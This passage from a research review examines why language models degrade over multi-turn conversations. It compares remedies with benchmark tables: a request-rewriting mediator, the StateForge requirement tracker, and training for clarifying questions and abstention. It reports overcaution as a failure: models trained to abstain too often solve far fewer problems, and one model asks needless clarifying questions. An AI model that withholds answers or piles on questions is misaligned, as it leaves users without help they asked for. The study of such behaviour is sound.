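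To improve the inference, the paper adds a mediator, a language model that reads the conversation and rewrites it as one complete request. The assistant receives only the rewrite. The mediator follows rules that another model wrote by comparing failed conversations with complete versions of the same requests, using five examples for each task.

One rule is to assume that users are dissatisfied unless they have explicitly approved the last answer. People, by contrast, usually treat a relevant next turn as acceptance. The rule probably works here because the simulated user moves on to the next detail whether or not the answer was right. With real users, it could lead the mediator to reopen matters that the users considered settled.

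| Model | Complete request | One piece per turn | With mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 73.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.1 | 48.5 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 (thinking) | 94.7 | 60.8 | 81.9 |

The table gives GPT-5.2's average for complete requests as 91.05, the mean of its four task scores, although the paper prints 92.7. Based on the table's figures, the mediator recovered 57–62% of the loss. The largest gains were in tool calls, where each model improved by at least 40 points.

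This doesn't show that poor inference caused all of the loss that the mediator recovered. The mediator also hides the assistant's earlier replies, and Zheng, Zhu and colleagues showed in their replays that deleting those replies can restore much of a model's performance without any rewriting. Giving the assistant both the rewritten request and the old conversation would help separate the two effects.

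The evidence against forgetting as the cause is stronger. The paper tested GPT-4o-mini with Mem0, a memory system that stores facts from a conversation and retrieves them when they seem relevant. Mem0 raised the average score only from 53.6 to 56.5. Summarising the conversation raised it from 53.6 to 54.7 but lowered the database score from 52.5 to 44.9. The model could usually see the relevant messages already, so retrieving them added little, and it still had to decide how they fitted together.

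### Keeping a list of what still applies

In the conversations behind the mediator results, users only add details. Zhang and colleagues built StateForge for conversations in which users also replace and withdraw them. After each user message, a second model called the tracker updates a list of the active requirements. The tracker records what the user said separately from the conclusions drawn from it, so that it can remove both when the user changes a requirement. In the restaurant example, replacing Manhattan with Brooklyn should also remove the shortlist of Manhattan restaurants.

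StateForge puts the updated list between the old conversation and the user's latest message. It also tracks the format the user wants and can make the assistant try again if the answer doesn't follow that format. The table shows how Qwen3.5-122B did on 125 medium-difficulty tasks.

| What the model receives | Mean score |
|---|---|
| The conversation | 0.367 |
| The conversation, with a rolling summary | 0.354 |
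| The conversation, compressed in two phases | 0.392 |
| The conversation and StateForge's list | 0.467 |
| The conversation and the true final requirements | 0.549 |
| The complete request alone | 0.778 |

The two compression methods made little difference. Like a summary that keeps both Manhattan and Brooklyn, they don't determine which value applies. StateForge's improvement was 0.100 (95% interval 0.030 to 0.171), so it probably helps, though how much is uncertain.

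Giving the model the true final requirements shows how much a perfect tracker could add. The model loses 0.411 in total because of the conversation. StateForge recovers 0.100 of this, and a perfect list would recover another 0.082. The remaining 0.229, more than half of the loss, can't come from a mistaken list.

The main difference between the last two rows is whether the model's input also includes the old conversation. Old requests and conclusions therefore seem to affect the answer even when the input lists the right requirements. This is a problem for the formula in *Intent Mismatch*, which assumes that the conversation no longer matters once the model has identified what the user wants. Other differences between the rows, such as where the list appears in the input, may also affect the results.

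The remaining gap also depends on the task. In the test with live tools, the same model scored 0.697 on complete requests and 0.764 when it had the true final requirements after a conversation, so the conversation apparently did no lasting harm there.

It's unclear whether StateForge's careful bookkeeping is what helps. Zhang and colleagues compared it with two simpler recaps that used as many model calls and as much text. In this second run, StateForge scored 0.428 and the recaps scored 0.403 and 0.441, differences small enough to be due to chance. A developer might do just as well with a plain restatement, which is also easier for a user to check.

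### Whether larger models could close the gap

*Intent Mismatch* claims that neither larger models nor better training alone can solve the problem. It argues that users leave out details, so their words could fit several requests. A larger model can only get better at guessing what an average user would mean.

This is right about details the user never gives. No model could infer from a request for a restaurant in Manhattan that the woman's father can't travel far. But in the benchmark used for this argument, the user has normally revealed every detail by the end. The older models did almost as well when given those details in one message as when given the original request, so very little information was missing. The mediator's success also shows that a language model can recover much of the request from the conversation.

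*Intent Mismatch* relies mainly on the claim that performance falls by a roughly constant 60% across models of different sizes. This figure appears to come from misreading a column in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*. That column gives the share of performance each model kept, which averaged 61%, so the average loss was 39%. The loss also varied between models, from 34% for Llama 4 Scout to about 50% for OLMo 2. In the new experiment in *Intent Mismatch*, DeepSeek lost 36% and GPT-5.2 lost 47%.

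Two direct comparisons suggest that size helps up to a point. Tack and colleagues tested three sizes of GPT 5.4 that did almost equally well on complete maths problems. When the request changed during the conversation, the smallest lost much more than the other two, which did about equally well. Zhang and colleagues varied the size of StateForge's tracker and found a similar pattern:

| Tracker size (billions of parameters) | Mean score |
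|---|---|
| 2 | 0.156 |
| 4 | 0.312 |
| 9 | 0.399 |
| 27 | 0.366 |
| 35 | 0.395 |
| 122 | 0.428 |

The trackers with 2 and 4 billion parameters were clearly worse than the largest. From 9 billion upwards, the differences could be due to chance. Very small models probably can't keep track of the requirements reliably, while larger ones need something other than size. This supports the claim that making models larger hasn't been enough, which is weaker than the claim in *Intent Mismatch*.

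The claim about training is harder to defend. Tack and colleagues improved a small Qwen model with a short course of training on changing requests. Zhang and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter model to update the requirements in its own reasoning, without a separate tracker. Its score on changing requests rose from 0.296 to 0.461, while its score on complete requests fell from 0.745 to 0.718. A lack of suitable practice therefore explains at least part of the problem.

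### Training models to ask

Common training methods may also discourage questions. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) point out that developers often ask people to compare possible next replies. A clarifying question looks incomplete beside a full answer, even if the answer is based on a guess. If someone asks about "football" without saying which sport they mean, the rater may prefer a confident answer about one sport to a clarifying question.

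Their solution was to judge a clarifying question by the answers it led to. Simulated users with different meanings in mind each answered the question, and the model then replied to each of them. The question was rated above a direct answer only if it led to the right answer for more users. Ties favored the direct answer, to discourage needless questions. Compared with training on ordinary ratings, this improved the match with users' expected answers by 4–5% and decisions about when to ask by 3%.

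Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, applied the same idea to longer tasks. They simulated the next few turns after each possible reply and scored the whole conversation:

score = task success − min(λ × length, 1) + interactivity

The length is the amount of text in the conversation, and λ sets how heavily it counts against the model. Another language model judged interactivity. Because the reward covers the whole conversation, the model can get credit for asking a question that leads to a better answer two turns later.

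They trained Llama 3.1 8B this way and compared it with the original model and with a version instructed to ask questions. GPT-4o-mini simulated the user.

| Measure | Original | Told to ask | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the target document (BLEU) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Programs that passed | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Maths problems solved | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |

Instructing the original model to ask questions produced some of the improvement, so it already had some ability to ask that it didn't use by default. Training improved it more. In a study of 201 people writing documents, those using CollabLLM, the trained model, finished 10.4% faster than those using the original model and 15.6% faster than those using the original model with instructions to ask, which often asked unnecessary questions.

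CollabLLM also asked too many questions. In a separate test, a version trained on programming asked for clarification on 52.8% of ambiguous questions, up from 16.3% for the original model. But it answered only 72.3% of clear questions directly, down from 90.4%, and asked an unnecessary question about the rest. One person in the writing study complained that it had asked for information they had already given. Such a question suggests that the assistant wasn't following the conversation, when a good clarifying question would suggest that it was.

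A clarifying question also has to give the user a turn to answer. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) describes models that write a question and then a plausible answer to it, even though the interface lets the user reply. Other models restate the request without asking anything. These failures became about twice as common when the researchers removed a reward for deciding correctly when to ask.

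Even well-formed questions may not help. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) tested models on working out what an ambiguous description referred to. One trained model asked questions and was right 78.2% of the time, while a model that never asked was right 79.2%. Counting questions would have made the first model look better at clarification.

Training can reduce this burden by limiting how many questions a model can ask. M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, hid details from descriptions of images and trained Qwen3-8B to recover them by questioning simulated users who might run out of patience. The reward was the share of hidden details the model recovered, weighted by importance. For example, if a user wants a picture of a family at breakfast for a furniture catalogue, a question about the table is worth more than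 one about the food.

They then compared the trained model with the original in 456 sessions with 76 people. With the trained model, people got images closer to the ones they were trying to match, answered fewer questions and spent less time. So an assistant can ask questions without asking needless ones like those in CollabLLM. The result covers only image generation, but the same principle would favour asking who will read the budget summary over asking where to put the table.

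### Training models to wait

A model that lacks a necessary detail can also hold back its answer, which should keep some early guesses from influencing later replies. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained models on conversations that revealed a problem piece by piece. In most of them, the model eventually received every piece and earned a reward for the right answer. The rest stopped before the problem was solvable, and the model earned a reward for writing "Abstain". Training started with short conversations and moved to longer ones as the model improved.

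Before training, Qwen3-8B scored 62.6% as high on problems revealed piece by piece as on the same problems given in one message. Training raised this to 75.1%, while copying answers from the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro left it almost unchanged at 62.7%. The trained model also recognised 73.4% of conversations in which it couldn't yet solve the problem, up from 33.5%. The training used only maths and programming, but it also raised the score on database queries revealed piece by piece from 46.1 to 63.2. The score on tool calls rose much less, from 48.5 to 52.3.

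The balance between the two rewards matters a lot. The next table shows how results for the smaller Qwen3-1.7B changed as the share of unsolvable training conversations increased.

| Unsolvable conversations in training | Share of score kept | Unsolvable conversations recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 58.8% | 23.0% |
| 0% | 64.3% | 17.4% |
| 10% | 71.9% | 68.4% |
| 20% | 70.8% | 69.5% |
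| 30% | 62.6% | 72.8% |
| 40% | 47.1% | 80.3% |
| 50% | 27.4% | 92.8% |

At 50%, the model withheld answers so often that it solved far fewer problems than before training. A test that measured only whether it avoided premature answers would have ranked this version first.

Waiting is also less useful in real conversations than in this benchmark, where the next detail arrives whatever the assistant writes. A real user who reads "Abstain" doesn't know what to add. A person in the assistant's place would normally say what is missing, which shows what they have understood and gives the user something to answer.

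### Which practices are missing

Very little of this evidence tests the interface separately, but the interface may matter when users withdraw requirements. A person who is asked for a table and later told to leave it out can cross it off their notes. In an ordinary chat, the original request stays in the text alongside the withdrawal, and the model has to ignore it in every later reply. Starting a new conversation with a single request containing only the current requirements avoids this problem.

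The explanations below are provisional. Most of the models are no longer current, and for several practices no experiment has compared all three explanations.

| Practice | Evidence for a lack | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Displaying understanding | Assistants often acknowledge a message without showing how they took it. Yet seven models restated research briefs with 97.3% accuracy when Kruthof asked them to. | They can do it but often don't by default. Small models may be unable to when requirements change. |
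| Asking | Seven models asked a question in fewer than 11% of real requests that lacked critical information. | They can do it but training favours immediate answers. Some agents also have nobody to ask. Choosing useful questions takes further training. |
| Accepting correction | The evidence is mixed. Two explicit revisions cost GPT 5.1 and GPT 5.5 at most three points in maths and database work, but GPT-4o kept more than 70% of its wrong answers when users only questioned them. | They can usually accept an explicit correction. Vague objections and earlier answers built on the misreading cause more trouble. |
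| Discarding what was withdrawn | More than half of Qwen3.5-122B's loss remained when it had the true final requirements as well as the old conversation. | They can't do it reliably while the old text is in view, and chat gives them no way to remove it. Training helps. |
| Resuming after a digression | No test described here has users break off a task and return to it. After two changes of task, GPT 5.1 stated the current request correctly 82% of the time. | Unknown. A lack of practice is plausible, since training on changing requests helped a small model. |
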